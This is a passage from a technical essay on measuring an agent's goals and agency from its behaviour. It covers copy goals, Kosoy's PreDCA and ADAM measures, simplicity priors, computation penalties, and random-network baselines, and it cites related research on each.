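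Even in that window, the highest-scoring goal may be too simple. Another reader of *PreDCA* compared happiness defined by chemical states of the brain with a fuller notion, under which it would be bad to put everyone's brain in a vat to make them feel happy. An average person's behaviour probably serves both about equally well, so the cruder goal scores higher because it is shorter.

The method can also favour the copy goal when the agent makes no errors. If every step has exactly one correct action, M is 1 and the copy goal has no advantage in agency bits, but most goals leave some choices open. If all four actions serve the goal equally well at one step in ten, the copy goal gains an average of 0.2 bits a step and makes up 1,000 bits in 5,000 steps. The method then ascribes to the agent a desire for the exact choices it happened to make at those open steps. The narrower goal in MacDermott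 and colleagues' CliffWorld experiment fitted the policy better for the same reason.

These figures are for a baseline that draws action sequences. With a uniform baseline over complete policies, the copy goal overtakes simpler goals much sooner, because a random policy has to match the agent's at every history that could occur. Suppose that the copy goal for a person needs a billion more bits to specify than a simple goal, though the true figure is unknown. With action sequences, four options and 10 per cent errors, the copy goal needs 1.6 billion steps to catch up, or about fifty years at one action a second. Now consider a thermostat with two possible readings and two actions that is wrong after a tenth of the possible histories at each step. Rearranging its errors among the histories at the same step leaves its expected utility unchanged, so log₂ M is at least about 0.47 bits for every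 history. The first thirty steps contain about 2.1 billion histories, which is enough to make up the billion-bit difference.

### Which errors count as preferences

These examples assume that 1,000 extra bits are enough to describe every error the agent ever makes, which is possible only if some rule produces the errors. If the errors are truly random and spread evenly over the run, the copy goal's description has to list them. The list takes 0.63 bits a step, which is exactly what the simple goal loses because the agent pursues it imperfectly, so the copy goal gains nothing as the run gets longer.

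Even in this case the simple goal is never far ahead. To see why, list all action sequences in order of how well they serve U, best first. The agent's sequence is among the first M, so U together with a position of about log₂ M bits identifies it. This gives

K(copy) ≤ K(U) + log₂ M + r, and hence score(copy) ≥ score(U) − r.

The term r covers the comparison routine, the number of steps and, where it matters, the environment model. For a given environment model, r grows only logarithmically with T. With a uniform baseline over action sequences, no goal can therefore outscore the copy goal by more than r, while the copy goal's lead over other goals has no upper limit. A lead of r can still be decisive, because 30 bits correspond to odds of a billion to one in the probability form.

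The method thus treats systematic errors as preferences and evenly spread errors as noise. Someone who always underestimates how long a job will take would count as wanting to finish late, while someone whose estimates are off by random amounts would not.

Systematic errors can look random. For example, an agent could take the same wrong action at every step where the corresponding decimal digit of the square root of 2 is a 7. Its errors would appear random and occur at about 10 per cent of steps. If the rule takes 100 bits to describe, the copy goal overtakes the simple goal after about 165 steps.

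An observer would have to find the rule first. No program can compute description lengths in general, and *PreDCA* assumes that the AI makes increasingly informed guesses about them, using something like logical induction. This is a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. With a uniform baseline, the AI would ascribe the simple goal until it found the rule, then switch to the copy goal. Perversely, it would count more of a person's mistakes as things the person wants as it got better at finding patterns in them.

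Random errors can also count as preferences if they are unevenly spread over time. Suppose a learner makes 50 patternless errors in its first 1,000 steps and none afterwards. Listing them takes about 360 bits, which roughly equals the copy goal's advantage in agency bits at step 1,000. As the run continues, the list stays the same length, but log₂ M keeps rising because a random sequence could have its 50 errors anywhere in the longer run. Each doubling of the run therefore gives the copy goal about 50 more bits. After 16,000 steps it has gained about 200 bits, which is probably more than the overhead r, so the method ascribes to the learner the goal of making its early mistakes.

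This matters for Kosoy's account of human irrationality, which *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* attributes to some combination of limited computation or information, error terms that vanish in the limit, and random noise or other effects outside the cognitive algorithm. With a uniform baseline, only evenly spread noise leaves the simple goal in place. Limited computation tends to produce the same mistake in the same situation, which a short rule can often describe, and errors that vanish with experience behave like the learner's. Kosoy also observes that people who learn that they were irrational tend to change their behaviour, which suggests that the error was not part of their preferences. This test is reasonable, but it does not rule out the copy goal, because a policy also covers the histories in which someone points out the mistake. The copy goal therefore matches the person's behaviour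 before and after the correction.

### Biases, preferences and simplicity

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) argue that we cannot use simplicity to tell a person's biases from their preferences. They split the person's policy π into a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns rewards into behaviour and contains all the person's rationality and biases. A pair (p, R) fits the policy if p(R) = π. Any reward function fits with some planner, because a planner can ignore the reward and always output π. Since many pairs fit, they ask whether the simplest one would be right.

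They find three degenerate planner-reward pairs that are close to the simplest possible. One combines a planner that always outputs the agent's policy π with a reward of zero everywhere. Another combines a planner that maximises immediate reward with R_π, which gives a reward of 1 for each action that matches π and 0 for any other. The last combines a planner that minimises immediate reward with −R_π. All three take only slightly longer to describe than π. No fitting pair can be much simpler than π, because applying its planner to its reward produces π. The proof assumes a programming language that can briefly express operations such as "apply the planner to the reward".

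The pair that matches human judgements is probably more complex, though Armstrong and Mindermann admit that their arguments for this are mostly qualitative. In anchoring experiments, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they were willing to pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable pair has to specify how much of each price is due to bias. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the policy does not contain this information, since people from different cultures, and even the same person at different times, judge such cases differently. Watching the person for longer would not help, because the argument already assumes perfect knowledge of the policy.

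Simplicity also fails to distinguish a reward from its opposite. For any planner and reward that together fit the agent's behaviour, reversing both gives another pair of similar complexity that produces the same behaviour.

The goal score is less permissive, because it gives credit only for doing better than random behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere gets no agency bits. The opposite of a goal that the agent serves well gets almost none, since nearly all random policies serve it better than the agent does. This leaves R_π, a copy goal that gives reward at each step, which gets the maximum number of agency bits under a uniform baseline.

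Behaviour alone cannot show that people serve their goals better than chance, so the claim that they do seems to be what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption, a belief about rewards or rationality that one has to bring to the observations. They think people share such assumptions, which would explain why people often agree about what others want. A follow-up post, *Normative assumptions need not be complex*, argues that simple assumptions can be enough to pick out a reasonable reward. But with a uniform baseline, assuming that people do better than chance is not enough, because the copy goal satisfies that assumption perfectly.

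Kosoy's reply in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* handles the copy goal well, but it does so by replacing the uniform baseline, so it doesn't solve the problem for measures that keep one. As in her 2020 definition, she asks how long a program must be to do as well as the agent, rather than how improbable it is to do so by chance. For the copy goal, that program has to reproduce π, so its length is K(π). The description length of the copy goal is about the same, so subtracting it leaves about zero or less, however long the agent runs.

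Kosoy also does not expect every policy to have a definite goal. She thinks there is no canonical way to ascribe one to a rock, and hopes for a stable answer only when a policy is highly agentic. For an ideal agent with a known prior, she conjectured that any two utility functions for which its policy is optimal are equivalent in a certain local sense. A commenter's question showed that this is false as stated, because the policy remains optimal if the agent's utility function is set to zero after some action that the agent never takes.

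## Random programs as the baseline

Kosoy answers the copy goal by comparing the agent mostly with simple policies. The *program baseline* does this by drawing a program at random and using the policy it computes. Short programs come up more often than long ones, so policies that follow a simple rule are common in this baseline, and any particular policy without a pattern is very rare.

To construct it, take the reference machine, which reads its program from a tape of zeros and ones, and fill the tape by flipping coins. The programming language has to be one in which no complete program is the beginning of another, so that the machine can tell where a program ends. A program of ℓ bits then comes up with probability 2^(−ℓ). The machine runs this program on a history and treats the output as the action for that history. Some programs run forever on certain histories and never return an action.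 The construction discards those and rescales the remaining probabilities so that they sum to one. (No algorithm can identify all the programs that need discarding, so nobody can compute this baseline exactly.)

Many programs compute the same policy, if only because one can always add instructions that do nothing. A policy's probability is the total for all its programs, and the shortest one alone contributes 2^(−K(π)), so

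ξ(π) ≥ 2^(−K(π)).

The longer programs add little to the total. For policies that cover a finite number of steps, the coding theorem puts the total within a constant factor of 2^(−K(π)).

In a toy language for the robot with thirty lamps, the program 00 switches every lamp on, 01 leaves every lamp off, and a 1 followed by thirty more bits sets the lamps individually. A random program then lights all the lamps with probability just over 1/4, compared with one in a billion under the uniform baseline. If the robot lights them all, "number of lamps" gets 2 agency bits instead of 30, and its score falls from 26 to −2. "First lamp" gets 1 bit and also scores −2, as does the constant goal. If the robot lights only 27 lamps, "number of lamps" still scores −2, because nearly all the random policies that do at least as well come from the program 00. The goals tie exactly only because of the description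 lengths assumed for them, but near-ties are typical of this baseline.

### A limit set by the agent's own program

The observed policy always counts among the policies that serve a goal at least as well as it does. Under the program baseline, those policies together therefore have a probability of at least 2^(−K(π)), and for every goal U

agency bits ≤ K(π) + c,

where the constant c allows for differences in how the machine encodes policies and goals.

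Using random programs as the baseline removes the copy goal's advantage, just as counting the length of the shortest program did. The copy goal can have about K(π) agency bits, but its description is just as long. If the description were much shorter, a program could produce the policy by trying every sequence of actions until the copy goal accepts one. That program would be shorter than K(π), which is impossible because K(π) is the length of the shortest program for the policy. The copy goal therefore scores about zero, even for the agent with rule-governed errors, where a uniform baseline over action sequences put it thousands of bits ahead.

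The program baseline also gives a more sensible result for systems that do almost nothing. Suppose a policy outputs the same one of N actions T times, and the candidate goal is to output that action as often as possible. Under a uniform baseline over action sequences, this goal has T · log₂ N agency bits. A heater that could turn on or off once a minute, but whose switch is jammed on, would have 525,600 bits after a year for the goal of heating as often as possible. The thermostat that always acted correctly for ten steps had only 10 bits for "every step". But "always heat" is one of the shortest programs. If it takes 7 bits, the jammed heater has at most about 7 agency bits under the program baseline, however long it has been jammed, and subtracting the description of the goal leaves nothing.

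### Optimal behaviour has a short description

Unfortunately, much the same happens to goals that we would want the method to find. Suppose the environment model ζ is computable, the agent acts a finite number of times, and computation is free. We can then write a program that contains a description of U, a description of ζ and a search routine. It works out the expected utility of every possible policy and follows the best one. This is the short phrase that defeated one of Kosoy's early definitions, "the optimal policy for U and ζ", turned into a program of about K(U) + K(ζ) + c bits. No policy serves U better than this one does, so whatever the observed policy is,

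Pr[EU(π′) ≥ EU(π)] ≥ 2^(−K(U) − K(ζ) − c).

Taking minus log₂ of both sides and subtracting K(U) gives

score(U) ≤ K(ζ) + c.

The upper bound on a goal's score no longer depends on the goal's length or on anything about the agent. If the environment is simple, no goal can score much above zero for any agent. The constant goal scores slightly below zero and the copy goal scores about zero, so in a simple environment neither is far behind the highest-scoring goal.

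In chess, for example, a program that plays perfectly by searching the whole game tree is short, since it needs little more than the rules and a loop. A world champion's agency bits for winning cannot exceed the length of that program. A beginner has fewer bits, because more short programs play at least that well, but the difference between the two cannot exceed that length either.

Even with low scores, the method would still ascribe a goal, possibly with great confidence. The constant c might be a few dozen bits or a few hundred, and in the probability form of the score, a difference of only 10 bits makes one goal about a thousand times more likely than another. But the leading goal's advantage would depend largely on how briefly the language can express things like "search all policies", which varies with the reference machine.

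If the simplicity prior doesn't penalise computation, the *best* policy for a simple goal in a simple environment is itself simple, and presumably much simpler than a person. In that case, one defence of the prior from the discussion of *PreDCA* is backwards. It held that policies which serve a simple goal better than the person does are too complex to have much weight. The AI in *PreDCA* also favours simple hypotheses about the universe, which keeps K(ζ) low.

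The claim can be true if the environment model contains facts the agent needs but cannot observe. Suppose an agent opens a safe by entering a patternless 20-bit code. The goal "open the safe" might take only 12 bits because it does not mention the code. A program that opens the safe has to contain the code, plus perhaps 4 bits for entering it. The goal therefore has 24 agency bits and scores 12, well ahead of the constant goal and the copy goal. If someone leaves a note with the code next to the safe, a short program can read the note, and most of the lead disappears. When computation isn't counted, an agent gets credit for what it knows in advance but hardly any for what it can work out.

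### Charging for computation

Nobody could run these short programs in practice. Searching the whole game tree of chess would take longer than the universe has existed, so it seems unfair to count the existence of such a program against the champion. Kosoy's first fix, in 2020, was to penalize programs for the resources they use.

In that version, a program P does not choose actions directly. It outputs a circuit, and the circuit then handles one step at a time, taking in its current internal state and the latest observation and returning an action and a new state. Running P is comparable to training a machine-learning system, and running the circuit is comparable to using the trained system. Kosoy counts five quantities:

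- the length of P
- the size of the circuit, as a measure of the time needed per step
- the memory the circuit needs, defined as the larger of its depth and the logarithm of its number of internal states
- the time P takes to produce the circuit
- the memory P takes to produce it

The total, C, is a weighted sum of these, using the logarithms of the two times. It makes sense to fix the coefficient of length at 1. Kosoy took logarithms so that searching through all strings of n bits adds about as much to C as storing n bits. A baseline can then give each program a weight of 2^(−C) instead of 2^(−length). Kosoy remarks that this has the same form as the Maxwell–Boltzmann distribution, in which the probability of a state falls exponentially with its energy. The coefficients take the place of quantities such as temperature.

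When running time adds to a program's bit count, the program that searches for the best policy has a higher count, and the ceiling on the goal score rises by the number of bits the search adds. The size of the rise depends on which way of serving the goal needs the fewest bits. For the ten-step thermostat, trying all 2^2,046 complete policies would add 2,046 bits if each doubling of the time adds one bit. Choosing the best action at each of the 2,046 histories in turn also finds the best policy and adds only about 11 bits, and the rule "heat when it is cold" needs no search. Counting running time therefore won't give a thermostat a high goal score. It makes a difference for goals such as winning at chess, where the fast programs are long or play badly and the short perfect one is slow.

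The penalty on computing time can change which goal is ascribed to the agent. Suppose the agent at the safe enters a second number after the code. This number has 30 bits and is the only solution to a puzzle. Anyone can check a solution immediately, but finding it requires trying about a billion candidates. Let "solve the puzzle" take 18 bits to describe, including the puzzle, and "open the safe and solve the puzzle" 32 bits. For simplicity, the only penalty is λ bits for each doubling of computing time, and among the programs that serve a goal, the one with the lowest penalty accounts for all the probability.

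A program can solve the puzzle by searching, which takes 18 bits to state the puzzle, 4 to enter the answer and 30λ for the time. Or it can simply store the answer, which takes 34 bits and almost no time. Doing both tasks costs 42 + 30λ bits with a search and 54 with a stored answer. Subtracting the description lengths of the goals gives these scores:

| Price λ | Open the safe | Solve the puzzle | Both |
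|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 4 | 10 |
| 0.05 | 12 | 5.5 | 11.5 |
| 0.2 | 12 | 10 | 16 |
| 0.4 or more | 12 | 16 | 22 |

If computation carries no penalty, the method ascribes the goal of opening the safe and treats solving the puzzle as incidental. Once the penalty exceeds 1/15 of a bit per doubling of computation, it ascribes both goals. Raising the penalty above 0.4 bits has no further effect, because storing the answer is then penalized less than searching for it.

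The goal is also penalized for computation, which Kosoy confirmed was intended when a reader asked whether it was a mistake. To see why this matters in the example, suppose the copy goal needs 3 bits more than the policy for its comparison routine. If goals are penalized for computing time, its score is −3 at every penalty rate. If goals are penalized only for length, the copy goal can use the short description that involves a search, 45 bits in all, while the random programs that match the agent must either take the penalty for the search or store the answer. At a penalty rate of 0.4 or more, the copy goal then scores 54 − 45 = 9. More generally, it would score up to the full penalty for the agent's own computation.

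Penalizing running time also makes the baseline computable to any accuracy. Programs that run for more than t steps have a combined weight of at most t^(−λ), so one can ignore them and bound the error. In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel expect that agents with arbitrarily high finite intelligence exist, because an agent can search by brute force for a policy that is good enough. Without a time penalty, a short program can't do this. If a 200-bit program found and followed a policy with 1,000 agency bits, that policy would have a 200-bit description, which would limit it to about 200 agency bits. With a penalty of 1 bit per doubling of running time, the search can succeed, but the program has to run for at least about 2^800 steps, since its length and time penalty must total at least 1,000 bits.

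The prices still have to be chosen. Kosoy expected that raising them would lower an agent's measured intelligence by at most a constant. That is reassuring if we only want to measure intelligence, but the ascribed goal can still change. In the example, it changes as the price rises, even though the highest score never falls.

### Beliefs that no program can compute

Kosoy's second repair still does not penalise computation, but uses the uncomputable Solomonoff prior as the environment model ζ. K(ζ) is then infinite, so the ceiling of K(ζ) + c disappears. The ideal agent for this prior is AIXI, computer scientist Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of an agent that maximises expected utility under the prior. AIXI is also uncomputable, and no program performs as well.

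For an agent that is less than ideal, however, a new upper limit replaces the old one. Suppose that utilities lie between 0 and 1, that the number of steps is finite, and that V is the highest expected utility any policy can achieve for U. A program can't compute expected utilities under the Solomonoff prior, but it can compute lower bounds on them, which improve as it runs more of the prior's hypotheses for longer. It can't tell how much further these bounds will rise, but it doesn't need to if it stores the first n binary digits of V. It can then wait until the bound for some policy reaches the stored number and follow that policy, whose expected utility is at most 2^(−n) below V.

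Storing the digits and marking where they end takes about n + 2 · log₂ n bits. So if the observed agent falls short of V by 2^(−n) or more, this program does at least as well, and

score(U) ≤ n + 2 · log₂ n + c.

An agent whose expected utility is a thousandth below the best can score at most about 17 bits plus the constant. To score 1,000 bits more than the constant, an agent would have to come within about 2^(−980) of the best. No person is likely to come that close for any goal we would want to ascribe to them. The uncomputable prior therefore breaks the near-tie only for nearly ideal agents.

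### ADAM

Kosoy's newer measure, the Algorithmic Descriptive Agency Measure (ADAM), uses this second repair. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* defines it as

g(π) = sup over U and M of [ min K(π′) − K(U, M) ],

where the minimum covers all policies π′ with

E[U | π′, ζ_M] ≥ E[U | π, ζ_M].

The goal U can be any computable utility function on infinite histories with values between 0 and 1. M can be any universal machine, and ζ_M is its Solomonoff prior. All description lengths are relative to a fixed reference machine M₀. K(U, M) is the length of the shortest program that outputs both U and M. The supremum, written "sup", is the highest value that any goal and machine reach or approach.

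ADAM looks for an interpretation of the policy, consisting of a goal and a set of beliefs. An interpretation scores well if it is short and any program that serves the goal as well as the policy does, under those beliefs, must be long. The 2020 definition allowed any beliefs and penalized them by how far they departed from the Solomonoff prior. ADAM allows only Solomonoff priors, but they can be defined on any machine, and it penalizes the complexity of describing that machine.

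Kosoy lists four properties that are easy to check:

- AIXI has infinite g.
- For a computable policy, g is at most about K(π). One can therefore think of g as the number of bits in the policy's description that contribute to its agency.
- For every number n there is a computable policy whose g is at least n and roughly equal to its own description length.
- Changing the reference machine M₀ changes g by at most a constant.

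The policies in the third property presumably resemble the program above that stores digits of V, in which nearly every bit brings the policy closer to the ideal.

The second property also limits g for simple machines. A policy that runs on a machine with n internal states can be described in at most about n · log n bits. With 100 states, two possible observations and two actions, a table of next states and actions has 200 entries of about 7.6 bits each, so g is at most about 1,500. Kosoy leaves open how close such a machine can get to its limit and how densely the possible values of g are spaced.

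### Three versions that may or may not agree

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* gives two variants that use a probability instead of the shortest program. Let q(U, M) be the probability that a policy drawn from the program baseline does at least as well as π for the goal U under ζ_M. Then

g′(π) = sup over U and M of [ −log₂ q(U, M) − K(U, M) ]

g″(π) = log₂ E[ 1 / q(U, M) ], with U and M drawn at random from ψ.

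Here ψ is a Solomonoff prior over pairs of goals and machines, which gives each pair a probability of about 2^(−K(U, M)).

The first variant, g′, is the highest goal score under the program baseline, except that the description also includes the machine M. The second, g″, can be read as the logarithm of the total weight in the probability form of the score. Dividing each weight by this total turns the weights into probabilities. In the original example with three lamps, the weights after "on, on, on" were 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The analogue of g′ is the logarithm of the largest weight, −1, and the analogue of g″ is the logarithm of their sum, 0.

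Up to a constant, g′ is no larger than g or g″. The shortest program that does as well as the agent contributes to q, so −log₂ q is at most the length of that program, and g′ is therefore at most g. The sum in g″ includes the term for the best pair, so g″ is at least g′. Whether all three are equal up to a constant is an open problem. Kosoy slightly prefers g because it is not known whether the third property holds for the other two.

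A large gap between g and g′ would require that many complicated policies do as well as the agent and no simple one does. *Occam Bound on Lowest Complexity of Elements* (Levin, 2014) discusses the same situation for sets of strings. The simplest members of a set each have the highest probability, but that probability can be negligible next to the combined probability of the complicated ones. One of Levin's examples is the set of all k-bit strings whose shortest descriptions are about k bits long. For k = 1,000, each member needs a program of about 1,000 bits. But most strings of that length belong to the set, so a random program of the form "print the following 1,000 bits" will usually output one of them. If the print instruction takes 20 bits, the whole set has a probability of around 2^(−20). If these strings were the policies that do as well as some agent, g would count about 1,000 bits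 and g′ about 20.

Picking out such a set requires knowing which strings have no shorter description. That requires knowledge of the halting sequence, the infinite list that records which programs eventually stop. Levin shows that every set with a large gap between its combined probability and the probability of its most likely member must contain a lot of information about this sequence. The difference between the logarithms of the two probabilities is at most roughly the amount of that information.

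*On the Conditional Complexity of Sets of Strings* (2019) has an explicit inequality for finite sets. If a set D has a combined probability of 2^(−b), with b rounded up to a whole number, then up to a constant

min K(x) ≤ b + 2 · K(b) + Λ(D),

where the minimum is over the members x of D and the term Λ(D) is small unless the set has a lot of information about the halting sequence. When D is the set of policies that do at least as well as the agent, b is the number of agency bits. For 1,000 agency bits, 2 · K(b) is only a few dozen bits. So if the environment model and the goal are computable and have no such information hidden in them, it makes little difference whether we use the shortest program or the total probability.

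A policy that never stops acting is more like an infinite string. *On the Algorithmic Probability of Sets* (Epstein, 2019) proves a similar result for the probability that a machine's possibly endless output begins with a member of a given set. It also shows that for a list of n yes-or-no questions with prescribed answers, some program of fewer than about n bits answers them all correctly, unless the list carries information about the halting sequence. So for agents with two actions, a goal that prescribes n particular choices gets at most about n agency bits from the program baseline, which is the number it gets from a uniform baseline over complete policies.

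These theorems don't solve Kosoy's problem, because ADAM ranks policies by their expected utility under an uncomputable prior. This ranking may well contain information about the halting sequence, in which case the bounds allow a large gap. Even without that information, the bound for finite sets allows the gap to grow slowly with b, whereas Kosoy asks for a constant.

### Agency by chance

Because g is at most about K(π), a short program cannot produce a policy with a high g unless it uses randomness. With coin flips it is easy to produce policies with long descriptions, since most strings of k bits have no description much shorter than k. Kosoy nevertheless expects most of these policies not to be agentic, and conjectures that for every program ϖ that turns an endless supply of coin flips r into a policy,

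E[g(ϖ(r))] ≤ K(ϖ) + a constant.

For g′, a short derivation shows that this is true, at least when the number of steps is finite. A random tape begins with the program ϖ with a probability of about 2^(−K(ϖ)), and the rest of the tape can then serve as the coin flips r. The program baseline therefore gives every set of policies at least 2^(−K(ϖ)) times the probability that ϖ gives it. For any particular goal and machine, a policy produced by ϖ ranks in the top share x of all such policies with a probability of at most x. So it scores s or more for that pair with a probability of at most 2^(K(ϖ) − K(U, M) − s). Adding this up for all pairs gives

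Pr[g′ ≥ s] ≤ 2^(K(ϖ) − s),

because the terms 2^(−K(U, M)) sum to at most one. The average of g′ is then at most K(ϖ) + 1.5, apart from constants due to the encoding.

Suppose a program flips a coin for each of a billion choices. It will typically produce a policy that takes about a billion bits to describe. But if the program is 20 bits long, the average g′ of its policies is at most about 22 bits, plus those constants. Kosoy's conjecture is about g, which may be larger than g′. The conjecture would follow from this derivation if g and g′ were equal up to a constant.

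Later edits to *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* did not change ADAM or settle whether its variants agree, but they renamed Physicalist Superimitation to Computational Superimitation.

### What an imitator could still improve

When the prior is already known, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* infers a goal by fixing ζ and treating every U with the highest score, or close to it, as a candidate. For an agent far from the ideal, the ceiling derived above means that the constant goal and the copy goal score only a modest number of bits below the highest score, so the set of candidates depends heavily on how close a score must be to qualify.

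Kosoy sees a related problem for an AI that is supposed to pursue a person's goals better than the person does. The AI can presumably infer the goals accurately only if the person's g is very large, but then the person is already close to optimal and the AI has nothing to improve. For smaller g, mistakes about the goals might cancel out the AI's gains from pursuing them better.

Kosoy prefers to give the AI more computing power than the person has, so that it could do better even if the person makes excellent use of a human brain. But this only helps if the measure gives a high score to a person who does well *for the computation available*. ADAM does not, because it compares the person with programs without penalising them for the computation they use. Kosoy expects to replace the Solomonoff prior and Kolmogorov complexity with "frugal" versions that take limited resources into account.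 The goals the AI ascribes to the person could then depend on how heavily computation is penalised, as with the safe and the puzzle.

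## Random neural networks as a measurable baseline

Nobody can compute the program baseline, but anyone with a simulator can draw random neural networks and measure how well they perform. A neural network used as a policy takes in an observation, such as the angle of a pole, passes it through layers of weighted sums, and outputs a score for each available action. The *weights* are the multipliers in those sums, and the *architecture* is the number and size of the layers. Each draw of the weights gives a policy, so a fixed architecture and a probability distribution over its weights define a distribution over policies, which is the baseline ξ.

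To estimate agency bits, we draw n networks, leave them untrained, let each one act in the simulator for several episodes, and average the utility it achieves. The simulator takes the place of the environment model. If k of the n networks do at least as well as the observed agent, then

agency bits ≈ −log₂(k/n).

The smallest nonzero share we can observe with n samples is 1/n, so we cannot measure more than about log₂ n bits, which is 13.3 bits for 10,000 networks. If none of the 10,000 matches the agent, we can be 95 per cent confident that the true share is below 3 in 10,000. This means the agent has more than 11.7 bits, but the sample gives no upper limit.

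Below the limit, counting is fairly accurate. If k networks succeed, the standard error is about 1.4/√k bits, or 0.14 bits for 100 networks. Running each network for only a few episodes can also make the estimate too low, because mediocre networks usually far outnumber good ones and a few of them will look as good as the agent by chance.

### Guessing the weights

*Analyzing Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks with Random Weight Guessing* (Oller, Glasmachers and Cuccu, 2020) applied this kind of sampling to five standard control tasks. In CartPole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. In MountainCar, a weak car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley, and MountainCarContinuous is the same task with adjustable force. In Pendulum, the agent swings up a rod, and in Acrobot, it swings up a two-part arm.

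The study used three network architectures. The first has no hidden layer and computes a single weighted sum for each action, the second has one hidden layer of four units, and the third has two such layers. For each architecture and task, the study generated 10,000 networks, sampling every weight from a standard normal distribution, and ran each network for 20 episodes. It took the scores that count as solving a task from public leaderboards.

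| Task | Networks that solve it, of 10,000 | Agency bits for solving it |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | more than 300 | at most 5.1 |
| MountainCarContinuous | 1 to 10 | 10 to 13.3 |
| MountainCar | 0 | more than 11.7 |
| Pendulum | 0 | more than 11.7 |
| Acrobot | 0 | more than 11.7 |

The CartPole figure is for networks with no hidden layer, and the MountainCarContinuous figure is for networks with two. The last three rows look alike only because of the sampling limit. The best random network for MountainCar averaged −120, close to the required −110, while the best one for Pendulum averaged −635, far from the required −140.

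CartPole is easy for random networks because the task has only four observations: the position and speed of the cart, and the angle and angular speed of the pole. A network without a hidden layer pushes right whenever a weighted sum of these is positive. More than 3 per cent of such networks push the cart in the direction the pole is falling, with roughly the right timing.

Uniformly random pushes do much worse than random networks. In the simulation, an uncorrected lean grows by about 8 per cent per step, so the longer the pole must stay up, the more exactly the early pushes have to cancel. The share of action sequences that manage this shrinks at about the same rate. By a rough calculation, keeping the pole up for 195 steps therefore gives at least about 20 agency bits. If the goal "keep the pole up" takes 10 bits more to describe than the constant goal, the method ascribes it to an agent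 that balances the pole when the baseline is random action sequences, but with random networks it ascribes the constant goal, which means the agent wants nothing.

(A uniform baseline over complete policies would give far more bits still, since the observations practically never repeat and nearly all complete policies are therefore average.)

The difference arises because a network responds the same way to similar situations. *Exploration Behavior of Untrained Policies* (2025) examines this in a toy model with very wide networks. An agent that follows one fixed random network tends to keep going in the same direction, while an agent whose weights change randomly at every step wanders. Achieving a goal such as getting 100 squares away in 100 steps could therefore count for a few agency bits against random networks and about 100 against random moves.

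### Sampling from a small programming language

Before this, Hernández-Orallo (2013), in *Complexity distribution of agent policies*, had sampled policies from a programming language small enough that every program halts. The language has six instructions, and he generated 1,900 programs of up to 20 instructions each. His agents act on a ring of 21 cells. Each cell contains a 0 or a 1, and a fixed rule updates the cells at every step. An agent can move and alter its own cell, and its reward depends on how many 1s are nearby.

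He defined the difficulty of an environment as log₂ of the number of policies one must draw to have a 50% chance of finding the best one, where simpler policies are more likely to be drawn. If the best policies have a combined probability p, this takes about 0.69/p draws, so the difficulty is only about half a bit less than the best policy's agency bits.

The estimates depended on sample size. For one rule, the difficulty rose from 8.9 bits with 1,900 policies to 12.4 with 9,500. The larger sample contained a better policy, with an average reward of 0.81 instead of 0.74, which raised the standard for "best". An observed agent provides a fixed standard, which avoids this problem at least until the agent's agency bits exceed the sampling limit.

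Hernández-Orallo also ran 100 agents that acted at random. Their rewards were close together, and he concluded that random actions do not reveal the structure of a task. For another rule, the random policies had rewards from 0.01 to 0.99 and averaged 0.40, while the random-action agents averaged 0.49. An agent with a reward of 0.45 would be better than the average random policy but worse than the average random-action agent.

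### Fifty-six baselines at once

Furuta, Matsushima and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Information Capacity*, used random networks to measure how hard a task is to learn. Their *policy information capacity* is the mutual information between a network's weights Θ and its return R,

I(R; Θ) = H(R) − E[H(R | Θ)],

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. It is high if different networks get different returns and each network gets much the same return every time. A variant replaces the return with whether an episode was close to the best possible.

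The experiments combined seven architectures with four weight distributions, with and without a constant term in the sums, and drew 1,000 networks from each of the 56 resulting versions. Over 13 tasks, the variant had a correlation of 0.81 with the performance of trained agents, while the original measure had a correlation of −0.30.

Furuta and colleagues call the dependence on the weight distribution the biggest limitation of their measures. In another experiment, they tested whether an architecture's capacity predicts its performance after training. For a simulated walking robot, the correlation was 0.78 when they drew the weights from a standard normal distribution, but −0.97 when they used a common alternative, a uniform distribution that narrows as the layers get wider.

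Mixing the 56 versions limits how much the choice of version can affect agency bits. A baseline that first picks a version at random gives any set of policies at least 1/56 of its probability under each version. The mixture's agency bits are therefore at least the lowest of the 56 figures and at most log₂ 56 ≈ 5.8 bits above it. Someone still has to choose the 56 versions, and a difference of 5.8 bits can be enough to change which goal is ascribed to the agent.

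### Do random networks favour simple behaviour?

Random networks can replace the program baseline only if they also make simple policies more likely. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) tested this on a network with seven on/off inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units and one on/off output. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so there are 2^128 possible functions, and a uniform draw would give each a probability of 2^-128, or 128 bits.

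They drew up to 10 billion sets of weights and counted how often each function came up. The frequencies closely followed the rule

Pr[function of rank r] ≈ 1 / (88.7 · r),

where rank 1 is the most frequent function. By this rule, the most frequent function has a probability of about 1.1 per cent, or 6.5 bits, and the millionth has about 26 bits. Valle Pérez and colleagues estimate that the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude, though this assumes that the rule holds far beyond what 10 billion samples can show. The frequent functions were all simple, as measured by how much a compression algorithm could shorten their lists of outputs.

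Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) ran a newer test in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*. They considered all networks of a given architecture, with weights of +1 or −1, that classify every image in a training set correctly, and estimated how well a typical one classifies new images. With 600 handwritten digits as the training set, the typical network in their smallest architecture classified 75 per cent of new digits correctly. The figure would be about 10 per cent if every function that fits the 600 digits were equally likely, so random networks strongly favour functions that capture real regularities.

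Ordinary training did better still, at 88.5 per cent, and the gap was larger with only 30 training images (58.7 against 28.5 per cent). Architecture mattered a little. With 600 digits, widening the network raised the figure for random weights to 77.1 per cent, and adding a layer lowered it to 72.9. But the evidence on width is mixed. *Deep lifts* (2026), which reviews this literature, mentions experiments in which wider networks did better after training but not when drawn at random.

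### Turning simplicity up and down

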